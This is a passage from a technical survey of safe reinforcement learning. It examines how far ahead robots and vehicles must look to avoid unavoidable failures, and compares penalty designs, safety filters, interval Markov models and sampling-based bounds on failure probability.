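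### Four robots and an untested number

Thomas and colleagues used four robots in the MuJoCo physics simulator: a one-legged hopper, a two-legged "cheetah", a four-legged "ant" and a humanoid. The cheetah fails if its head touches the ground, and the others fail if they fall over. All four earn rewards for moving forward, minus a small penalty for effort. The standard hopper, ant and humanoid also earn a bonus at every step for staying up, which the researchers removed so that the algorithms would not learn safety from the task reward alone. They trained each algorithm five times per robot, with γ = 0.99.

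SMBPO matched or beat the returns of four model-free safe-learning algorithms, with a fraction of their safety violations. This comparison does not show how much the penalty contributed, because an agent with a model usually needs less real practice and so has fewer chances to fall. MBPO, the algorithm SMBPO builds on, is a fairer comparison because it amounts to SMBPO with C = 0. It learned about as quickly as SMBPO but had more violations. When the researchers fixed C by hand, larger values substantially reduced violations but slowed the growth of returns.

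Thomas and colleagues tried look-aheads of 5 and 10 steps and kept 10 because it worked slightly better. With rewards between 0 and 1, the change from 5 to 10 also raises the penalty C from 0.05 to 0.11, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the look-ahead. They never measured H*, the largest number of steps an unavoidable fall can take, and they call it unknown. The experiments are good evidence that the penalty reduces falls, but they do not test whether 10 steps are enough to cover H*.

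Honari, Tamizi and Najjaran (2024) later adopted the same value, H* = 10, for all seven tasks in *Safety Optimized Reinforcement Learning via Multi-Objective Policy Optimization*. These include walking robots with a speed limit, a drone that flies in circles and a robot hand that must turn an egg without crushing it. The longest unavoidable failure is unlikely to take the same number of steps in all of them. Their algorithm does not predict trajectories, so H* only affects the penalty and the weight given to predicted risk. They report considerably fewer violations than existing methods, but they also tuned a separate caution setting for each task, which may have made up for a wrong H*.

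### How long falls take

The duration of ten steps depends on the length of the control step. *SafeExplorer* (2026) lists a control step of 0.05 s for the simulated cheetah and ant, so ten steps last half a second.

Recent measurements on humanoids suggest that falls can take longer. Feng, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Active Reachability Learning for Humanoid Recoverability Monitoring*, trained a network to predict whether a Unitree G1 robot can regain its balance. Under the hardest pushes in simulation, an average of 0.58 s, or 29 time steps of 0.02 s, passed between a confident prediction of failure and the torso hitting the ground. Prabhakaran, Grizzle and Mungai (2025), in *Standing Tall*, simulated pushes to Digit, a two-legged robot, while it was standing and measured an average of 1.17 s between the warning and the fall. The longest falls, which determine H*, must take longer than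 these averages.

However, neither figure measures T(x), because both depend on the controller. When Prabhakaran and colleagues switched Digit to another controller at the moment of the warning, it stayed up in 97% of the runs that would otherwise have ended in a fall, so in those runs the fall was still avoidable when the warning came. Feng and colleagues' prediction likewise applies to one fixed balancing policy, and a better policy might have prevented some of the falls.

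To get a lower bound on T_f from a fall, researchers would have to know when the fall became unavoidable for every controller, and that moment is hard to find. *SafeFall* (Meng, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes the change from a recoverable stumble to a certain fall as gradual and leaves it out of the training data. It labels the first two-thirds of each recorded run as safe and the last 0.1 s before impact as falling. In a 3 s run, this leaves 0.9 s unlabelled, and the fall may have become unavoidable at any point in that time.

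### Longer predictions, larger errors

A designer who does not know H* could look further ahead, but the model's errors would then build up over more steps. Suppose that a learned model of x′ = 2x + u predicts every next state 0.001 too low. If the model and the real system receive the same actions, the error doubles at each step and grows by another 0.001. It reaches 0.03 after 5 steps, 1.0 after 10 and 8.2 after 13.

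The state 1.001 is doomed, and the system fails at step 13 even under the best action, u = −1. But the model predicts a next state of 2 × 1.001 − 1 − 0.001 = 1.001, so in the model the system stays there forever, and a look-ahead of any length misses the failure.

Newer model-based algorithms therefore often choose how far to predict according to the model's accuracy. *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (2025) ends a predicted trajectory when the model's uncertainty passes a threshold. *Double Horizon Model-Based Policy Optimization* (2025) predicts 20 steps to generate a realistic range of states, but only 5 to train the policy, because longer training trajectories can make the gradients explode. These lengths were chosen from tests on ten tasks that measured return, not safety. Such methods find how many steps a model can usefully predict,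 but safety requires predicting T_f steps, and the model is not guaranteed to be accurate for that long.

A network that learns about falls directly from recorded runs avoids the errors of a learned model. Ju, Peters and Arenz (2026), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Receding-Horizon Safety Critic and Differentiable Action Shields*, trained networks to predict whether a simulated four-legged robot would still be up H steps later. When they varied this horizon, they found that longer horizons were better at preventing delayed falls but were harder to learn and could make the robot too cautious in new conditions.

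Long horizons can cause viable states to be labeled unsafe here, which is a different problem from the one they cause in a planner. If the robot falls 50 steps after some state, the cause may be a mistake it made 10 steps before the fall, and the original state may have been viable. The training label still marks that state as unsafe if the horizon covers all 50 steps. Ju and colleagues reduce this effect by giving less weight to states many steps away from the fall.

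### A penalty that grows with the clock

Sue, Choudhary and colleagues (2024), in *Q-learning-based Model-free Safety Filter*, object to assuming that every doomed state fails within a known number of steps. They also point out that discounting shrinks a fixed penalty, so a long delay blurs the difference between safe and doomed states. Their filter learns a safety value for each action and replaces any action whose value is too low. A safe step earns between 0 and 1, and a failure at step t of an episode costs

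1/(γ^t·(1 − γ)).

The designer does not need T_f to set this penalty. Suppose the robot is in a doomed state at step t and fails k steps later. The penalty is 1/(γ^(t+k)·(1 − γ)), and discounting over k steps multiplies it by γ^k, so its size at the doomed state is 1/(γ^t·(1 − γ)) for any k. The rewards before the failure add up to less than 1/(1 − γ), so every doomed state that leads to a recorded failure has a negative value. Safe states have positive values.

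Instead, the penalty grows with the length of the episode. At γ = 0.99, the penalty for a failure is 100 at step 0 and 2.3 million at step 1,000. The rule for C also requires a single penalty of 2.3 million for a delay of 1,000 steps. The filter therefore cancels the discounting by setting the penalty at each step as if the failure had been delayed since the start of the episode.

Sue and colleagues have to assume a maximum episode length, because the penalty would otherwise have no limit. This brings back a weaker form of the assumption they wanted to avoid. A doomed robot that can stay up until the episode ends never receives the penalty, so its state looks safe. For example, in the system x′ = x + x², a state 0.0005 above the viability kernel lasts about 2,000 steps and would look safe in an episode of 1,000 steps. Most falls are much shorter than that, so it is more plausible to assume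 that they fit into an episode than into ten steps. Even then, the filter can mistake doomed states for safe ones near the end of the episode.

The same physical state also has different values at different times. A doomed state has a value of −100 at step 0 but about −15,000 at step 500. Sue and colleagues' lower limit on this value, −(1 + γ)/(1 − γ), or −199, is correct only at the start of an episode. Their theory includes the time in the state, but in their test on a soft robotic limb, the network received only the limb's angles and their rates of change.

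In theory, the filter should replace any action whose value is zero or less, but the researchers used a threshold of about 67 for a simulated car and 90 for the limb. They attribute the limb's high threshold to differences between the simulator and the real limb. The limb stayed within its 30° limit, although the simulator's typical error was about 15°.

The simulated car had to steer around an obstacle at constant speed. With the filter, it had no violations in any of ten training runs and an average return of 7.1. An agent trained with an ordinary large penalty also had no violations, but its return was −2.1. The fading penalty therefore caused no failures in this task.

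### Using the stopping time

For vehicles, the time needed to stop is a natural look-ahead. Daubt and Redder (2026), in *C-STEP*, recommend the longest time the vehicle can take to stop from its top speed. Their program samples many control sequences of this length and estimates the volume of positions that the vehicle can reach without a collision. It then multiplies the reward for approaching the target by the logarithm of this volume, scaled by a safety coefficient, so the agent receives a larger reward where it has more room to manoeuvre. The volume carries little information if the look-ahead is so long that every sampled path ends in a collision, or so short that hardly any does.

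Daubt and Redder used a horizon of 1 s for a simulated drone that had to fly past an obstacle of varying width. Over 100 maps, the success rate rose from 82% with the ordinary reward to 99% with the most cautious setting, while the average time to pass the obstacle rose from 6.6 to 7.6 s. They list the lack of a comparison with other safe-learning algorithms as a limitation.

The stopping time is exactly T_f for the car that can only brake, but it may be too short for a vehicle that can steer. If the vehicle has to swerve around one obstacle and then stop before another, the manoeuvre takes longer than braking in a straight line. A vehicle that only just fails to complete it was already certain to crash when it started, but the crash comes after more than the stopping time. The volume estimate also counts a path as free if it ends at full speed just in front of a wall.

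A walking robot has no stopping time in this sense, because it can fall over while standing still. Feng and colleagues instead use the time it takes to regain balance. They assume that if their balancing policy can prevent a fall, it will bring the robot to a standstill within 150 time steps, or 3 s. Looking 3 s ahead is then enough to judge the policy, even if a robot that will eventually fall can stay up for longer. This assumption is also easier to check than a value for T_f, because researchers can time successful recoveries in simulation.

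The monitor switches to the balancing policy when it predicts a fall or is too uncertain. Under the hardest pushes, this reduced falls with a good walking controller from 12.2% to 8.9% of runs. With a deliberately impaired controller, falls dropped from 48% to 21%, but the monitor intervened in 95% of runs.

### Counting affordable mistakes

*Criticality and Safety Margins for Reinforcement Learning* (Grushin, Woods and colleagues, 2024) defines the criticality of a moment as the reward an agent is expected to lose if its next n actions are random. The safety margin is the largest n for which this expected loss stays within a limit the user sets.

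Measuring the loss requires many simulations, which is too slow during operation. A quick warning signal, such as the difference between the agent's estimated values for its best and worst actions, therefore replaces the measurement. Comparing this signal with measured losses at 1,000 moments for up to 32 random actions gives margins that should hold with 95% confidence.

The simulations also need a look-ahead, but its length comes from the discount factor γ, not from the system. The program stops at the first step h at which γ^h is below a chosen error. For γ = 0.99 and an error of 1%, h is 459. A failure after that step has little effect on the measured loss, however serious it is.

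The tests used two Atari video games instead of robots. In the shooting game Beamrider, one agent could take an average of 9.2 random actions with a loss limit of 1, but only 2.5 just before it lost. The warning signal was in its highest 5% for 47% of this agent's losses, and for 22% of the losses of an agent trained with a different algorithm. A human supervisor who watched only those moments would have missed more than half of each agent's losses.

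The safety margin resembles the time left to brake more than T(x). A car 45 m from a wall at 20 m/s can coast for 10 steps of 0.1 s before it must brake fully. If it brakes fully in a random half of the steps, it can continue for about 27 steps on average before it can no longer avoid the wall. Random mistakes partly cancel out, so a margin based on them overestimates the time available to a controller that keeps making the same mistake.

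The margin is also misleading once failure is unavoidable. A car that can no longer stop will hit the wall whatever it does, so random actions lower its reward only slightly more and its criticality is low. Grushin and colleagues acknowledge a similar problem when the agent's own policy leads to the loss, and they rely on the warning signal staying high then.

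## Systems with chance: probabilities and expected times in place of a deadline

When chance affects the outcome of an action, there is usually no fixed bound T_f on the time to failure. Suppose a robot has reached a state where it fails with probability 10% at every step, whatever it does. It fails eventually with probability 1, after 10 steps on average. But it survives for more than 50 steps with probability 0.9^50, or about 0.5%, and the probability of survival stays above zero after any finite number of steps.

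Chance also removes the sharp boundary of the viability kernel. Engineers often model disturbances with a normal distribution, which has no largest value, so a large enough disturbance can make the system fail from almost any state. No state is then viable in the original sense. *Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning* therefore defines a state as viable over a limited time, if some policy keeps the system out of the failure set for T steps with probability at least 1 − δ. For example, if the best policy fails with probability 0.1% per step and δ is 5%, a state is viable for T = 51 but not for T = 52.

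### Failure within H steps with probability q

In an appendix, Thomas and colleagues outline a replacement for T_f but do not test it in experiments. They call an action p-safe if some policy used after it keeps the probability of ever failing below p, and p-irrecoverable otherwise. They assume that after any p-irrecoverable action, the system fails within H steps with probability at least q, whatever the agent does next.

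The penalty C again applies at every step after a failure. A p-irrecoverable action leads to failure within H steps with probability at least q, and at best earns r_max forever otherwise. A p-safe action can lead to failure with probability up to p, perhaps immediately, and earns at least r_min forever otherwise. The p-safe action is worth more if C is positive and exceeds both

[r_max·(1 − qγ^H) − (1 − p)·r_min]/(qγ^H − p)

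and

[r_max·(2 − q − γ^H) − (1 − p)·r_min]/(γ^H − p).

Both expressions reduce to the deterministic rule for C when p = 0 and q = 1. The values below are for the robot that fails with probability 10% per step, with γ = 0.99, rewards between 0 and 1, and p = 1%.

| H | Probability q of failing within H steps | Smallest C |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 65% | 0.71 |
| 23 | 91% | 0.39 |
| 50 | 99.5% | 0.67 |
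| 100 | 99.997% | 1.78 |

All four rows describe the same state, so the designer can use the one with the smallest C. If H is short, the failure may well come later than H, but a longer H means that discounting shrinks the penalty more.

A large enough penalty can offset any finite delay in a deterministic system, but not in a system with chance, because the penalty also falls on p-safe actions that happen to end badly. Raising the penalty C helps only if qγ^H is greater than p. With p = 1% and γ = 0.99, no penalty is enough once H exceeds 458 steps, because discounting then leaves less than 1% of the penalty even if failure is certain.

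Thomas and colleagues also remark that q cannot be greater than p. If that were always true, qγ^H would be smaller than p and no penalty would work. The remark holds if some action has a failure risk of exactly p. The rule is therefore useful only when every action's failure risk is either clearly below p or far above it.

Even then, choosing only p-safe actions does not keep the total risk below p. Suppose an agent can rest, which is safe but earns nothing, or gamble, which earns a reward of 1 but fails 1% of the time. Each gamble is p-safe for p = 2%, because the agent could rest forever afterwards. But an agent that gambles 100 times in a row fails with probability 63%.

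### A lower bound on the expected time to failure

If there is no longest time to failure, a designer can still ask about the average time. Dyna-SAuR, the algorithm in *Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning*, obtains a lower bound on this average from a learned value. It trains a safety filter, a network that determines which actions the agent may take and replaces a forbidden action with the nearest permitted one. The filter receives a reward of 1 for every safe step and −1/(1 − γ) if the system fails, which ends the run.

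For a run that fails after T steps, the filter's return is

(1 − γ^T)/(1 − γ) − γ^T/(1 − γ) = (1 − 2γ^T)/(1 − γ).

At γ = 0.99, the return ranges from −100 for an immediate failure to 100 for a run that never fails. The value Q of a state is the average return over all possible runs:

Q = (1 − 2·E[γ^T])/(1 − γ),

where E stands for the average. The next step uses Jensen's inequality, which states that the average of a convex function is at least the function of the average. Since γ^T is convex in T, E[γ^T] is at least γ^(E[T]). Substituting this and solving for E[T] gives

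E[T] ≥ ln[(1 − Q·(1 − γ))/2]/ln γ.

For γ = 0.99 and Q = 80, the expression in square brackets is 0.1, so the expected time to failure is at least ln 0.1/ln 0.99, or about 229 steps.

A high average can hide an immediate danger. A system that always fails at step 229 has a value of about 80, but so does one that fails immediately with probability 10% and otherwise never fails. The same value also limits the probability of an early failure, although the paper does not use it this way. Any run that fails within k steps contributes at least γ^k to the average of γ^T, so

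P(T ≤ k) ≤ (1 − Q·(1 − γ))/(2γ^k).

With Q = 80, the probability of failure is at most 11% within 10 steps, 17% within 50 and 27% within 100.

Both bounds apply only to one filter combined with one way of choosing actions. A better filter might last longer, so neither bound can show that failure from a state is inevitable. Both also require an accurate value. If the network estimates 95 when the true value is 80, the formula gives 367 steps instead of 229. During training, Dyna-SAuR uses the lower of two networks' estimates, a common precaution against overestimation that does not guarantee accuracy.

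The filter trains entirely in a learned model made up of seven networks. The algorithm also counts it as a failure when the system enters a region where these networks disagree too much. This makes the filter restrictive at first. As the agent collects more data, the networks agree over a larger region and the filter permits more actions.

#### An interval for T_f chosen by hand

Dyna-SAuR also needs a rough value for T_f, the maximum time to failure, which according to the paper is infeasible to compute for most systems. The value is used to train the filter from states where it can still prevent a failure. Just before a crash, failure is already unavoidable, while a state long before the crash gives the filter little to correct.

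They therefore choose an interval they expect to contain the true maximum. It runs from 10 to 50 steps for a cart that balances a pole, and from 20 to 100 for a two-legged walker. After each failed run in the model, the program picks states that occurred within this range of steps before the failure and starts new training runs from them.

These limits are not proven, unlike the enclosures from interval arithmetic. In a deterministic system with T_f = 30, a state 31 to 50 steps before the failure must be viable, because every doomed state leads to failure within 30 steps. A state 10 to 30 steps before the failure may already be doomed. An error in the limits wastes training time or leaves gaps in the filter's experience, but it does not invalidate the bound on E[T].

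#### Results for the cart and the walker

The cart had to approach the end of its track quickly without hitting it or letting the pole tilt more than 24°. The walker had to keep its height and tilt within limits. If it jumped too hard, nothing it did in the air could keep it under the height limit. The researchers trained each algorithm ten times per task.

Dyna-SAuR had at least a hundred times fewer failures than the other three algorithms, and at most one failure in each training run with the cart. It had the highest return of the safe algorithms for the cart, and a return similar to the best of them for the walker. An algorithm without safety measures had a higher return in both tasks. Changing the filter's discount factor from 0.99 to 0.98 or 0.995 did not significantly change failures or returns in the cart task.

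These counts leave out the initial data, which the researchers collected without safety constraints: 30,000 steps for the cart and 4 million for the walker. The other algorithms received the same number of uncounted steps, so the comparison is fair, but it does not show that a robot could learn from scratch with so few failures. The walker's performance also stopped improving early, which the researchers attribute to the difficulty of expanding the region of agreement with 17 state variables.

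### A penalty from the diameter and the controllability

ROSARL, a method by Nangue Tasse and colleagues, uses an expected time directly in the penalty. It starts from the diameter D, the longest expected time to reach an end state. An expected time can be finite even when individual runs have no maximum length.

In a random environment, the penalty also depends on how much the agent's actions matter. Nangue Tasse and colleagues measure this by comparing how likely two policies are to end safely, from the starting state where they differ most. The controllability C (a different quantity from the penalty C above) is the smallest such difference over all pairs of policies. They say it is 1 for deterministic tasks and 0 for tasks where actions have no effect. As written, the definition also gives 0 whenever two different policies are equally safe from every state, such as policies that take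 different safe routes to the same goal, so such pairs have to be left out.

The agent receives the following reward for entering an unsafe state, or R_min if that is lower:

(R_min − R_max)·D/C.

The example is a chain of four states. From the start, the first action leads to a middle state with probability 1 − p and to the unsafe state with probability p. The second action reverses these probabilities. From the middle state, the agent reaches the goal with probability 1 − p at each step and otherwise stays there. Every step has a cost of 1.

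If p = 0, the safe route takes two steps and the unsafe route takes one. The penalty must exceed 2, which matches the formula. The last column of the table comes from directly comparing the expected returns of the two actions.

| p | Diameter D | Controllability C | Penalty from the formula | Smallest penalty that works |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 0.25 | 2 | 0.5 | 4 | 2.3 |
| 0.45 | 2 | 0.1 | 20 | 2.8 |
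| 0.9 | 10 | 0.8 | 12.5 | 11 |

At p = 0.9, the second action is safer, but the agent then waits 10 steps on average in the middle state. A penalty equal to the diameter alone, 10, would be too small. The formula's penalty is large enough in every row but can be far larger than necessary. Nangue Tasse and colleagues claim that any smaller penalty makes the optimal policy unsafe, but the chain is a counterexample, since a penalty of 3 is already enough at p = 0.25.

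Computing C requires the outcome probabilities of every policy from every state. With 100 states and four actions, there are about 10^60 deterministic policies. The diameter is also hard to compute, so the algorithm assumes C = 1 and uses the gap between its highest and lowest learned values to set the penalty.

When the environment is random, the algorithm relies on feedback to correct this assumption. Each accident lowers the learned values, which widens the gap and raises the penalty. By a rough calculation, if the agent still fails with probability f from its worst state, the penalty settles at about 1/(1 − f) times its size without accidents, or twice that size when f = 50%. But if the agent keeps entering a doomed state, where f = 1, the penalty never settles in a task without discounting.

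#### Lava and simulated robots

In the lava grid, a random action replaced the agent's chosen one in 0%, 25% or 50% of steps. In more random grids, the agents learned larger penalties and took longer, safer routes. They still fell into the lava more often than in less random grids, partly because they started next to it. Compared with fixed penalties from 0 to 5, the learned penalty balanced safety and training time well.

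The researchers also tested a simulated robot that had to reach a goal among several hazards, with ten training runs per algorithm. Two algorithms designed for safety constraints achieved about the same returns as an ordinary one, but the robot still collided fairly often with all three. Adding the learned penalty to the ordinary algorithm greatly reduced collisions, although returns were lower. In a simpler task with one large obstacle, random actions had little effect on the failure rate. In a 2024 poster, Nangue Tasse and colleagues report that the robot learned a short or a long safe path depending on the noise.

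*An Unreasonably Simple Approach to Safe RL* (Nangue Tasse, Nemecek and colleagues, 2026) presents a later version of the method. This version sets the penalty in the same way, works with any basic learning algorithm and adds no settings to tune.

### Interval Markov models

An interval Markov model can give a proven bound on the probability of failure, while a learned value gives only an estimate. An ordinary Markov model lists the probability of each move from one state to another. *Data-Driven Factored Abstractions of Stochastic Systems* (2026) defines an interval model as one in which only a range is known for each probability. Such ranges arise when each state of the model is a box that contains many real states. For example, a random policy may brake with probability 60% at one end of a box and 80% at the other.

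Suppose a system starts in box A. At each step, it moves to box B with probability between 5% and 20%, and otherwise stays in A. From B, it fails with probability between 40% and 70%, and otherwise returns to A. To find the highest probability of failure within k steps, the program works backwards from the last step and always gives the most dangerous move as much probability as its range allows. To find the lowest, it works backwards in the same way but gives that move as little probability as its range allows.

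| Steps k | Lowest probability of failure from A | Highest probability of failure from A |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 0% |
| 2 | 2.0% | 14% |
| 3 | 3.9% | 25% |
| 10 | 16% | 72% |

The two columns play the same role as the lower and upper bounds on T(x) in a deterministic system. If the agent can choose between actions, the program can also select the safest action at each step when it calculates the lowest probability. If this probability is at least q after H steps, no choice of actions can bring the risk below q. An interval model could therefore supply the H and q that Thomas and colleagues have to assume.

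#### Pendulums and carts, 2020 to 2022

Early applications to neural controllers covered only a few steps. In *Probabilistic Guarantees for Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Bacci and Parker (2020) studied controllers whose faulty hardware carried out each action twice with probability 20%. They used interval arithmetic to track boxes of states, but an ordinary Markov model was enough because they knew the fault probability exactly. For a pendulum with two state variables, the first model had up to about 160,000 boxes and the calculation took roughly 50 minutes. A cart-pole with four variables needed up to 75,000 boxes and 30 minutes. Over the seven steps covered by both calculations, Bacci and Parker proved that the pendulum could not fail from some starting regions, and they bounded the cart-pole's probability of failure close to zero for large parts of its starting region.

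Bacci and Parker (2022), in *Verified Probabilistic Policies for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, used interval models for neural networks that choose their actions at random. They proved that the model's highest probability of failure within k steps is never below the true probability. For a pendulum that started almost upright, the bound on the probability of failure within six steps was 5.7% and took 71 minutes to compute. This implies an expected time to failure of at least 7 × 0.943, or 6.6 steps, which is correct but of little use.

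The short horizon is less of a weakness here because the failure set already included the positions and speeds from which the pendulum could no longer return upright. The calculation therefore did not have to continue until the pendulum fell over.

The shape of the regions strongly affected the bounds. For a bouncing ball that a paddle had to keep in motion for 20 steps, the analysis gave a bound of 63% on the probability of failure when it used rectangular boxes. With octagons and the same settings, it proved that failure was impossible.

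#### Ranges that lose information

Some of this looseness comes from giving each box its own range of probabilities. Suppose a gust of wind occurs with probability 1/5 and always carries the system into one of two neighbouring boxes. The system may land in either, so the lowest probability for each box is zero. The model then allows the system to avoid both, although it must land in one of them with probability 1/5. *Beyond Interval MDPs* (2025) solves this by also storing ranges for groups of boxes.

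Smaller boxes do not always give better bounds. The system x′ = 2x + u doubles the width of every box, so the doubled box never fits inside one of the original size. If we add a random disturbance, the lowest probability of moving to any single box therefore remains zero, however small the boxes are. *On the Optimality of Uncertain MDP Abstractions* (2026) proves that for certain systems, an interval model can give only the useless bounds 0 and 1 on the probability of reaching a target safely.

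If the engineer does not know the dynamics, a program can estimate the ranges from data. The result then involves two probabilities. In *Data-Driven Abstraction and Synthesis for Stochastic Systems with Unknown Dynamics* (2025), the policy must succeed with probability at least ρ, but this guarantee has up to a β chance of being false because of misleading data.

### Bounds from sampled runs

A designer can also avoid boxes and count failures in simulated runs. In *Scenario Generation for Risk-Aware Reinforcement Learning with Probably Approximately Safe Guarantees*, Prashant and Easwaran (2026) use 1,000 runs to calculate lower and upper bounds on the probability that a policy violates its safety constraints, with 99.9% confidence. Their program also draws a strict and a generous boundary around the states it classifies as safe. It then continues training from starting states that tend to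 lead between the two boundaries.

| Task | After ordinary training | After training on the uncertain zone | After more ordinary training instead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cart-pole | 21% to 48% | 10% to 15% | 21% to 43% |
| Four-legged "ant" | 11% to 41% | 9% to 18% | 20% to 45% |

The extra training improved the policy and made the figures more precise, and average rewards also rose. Prashant and Easwaran compared seven training methods, including their own, which gave the lowest upper figure in both tasks.

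The lower figures should be treated with caution, because the theorem used to calculate them gives only an upper bound on the violation probability. The ranges in the first column, which are 27 and 30 percentage points wide, are also wider than sampling alone requires. For a fixed policy, a standard inequality shows, at the same confidence, that the failure rate in 1,000 independent runs is within about 6 points of the true probability, which would give a range about 12 points wide.

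Sampling works for systems far too large for a grid, such as the ant, but the guarantee applies only if the policy meets the same conditions in use as in the simulated runs. The guarantee also covers only that policy. An 18% risk of failure may mean that the ant sometimes starts in a state where failure is unavoidable, or that a better policy would have kept it upright.
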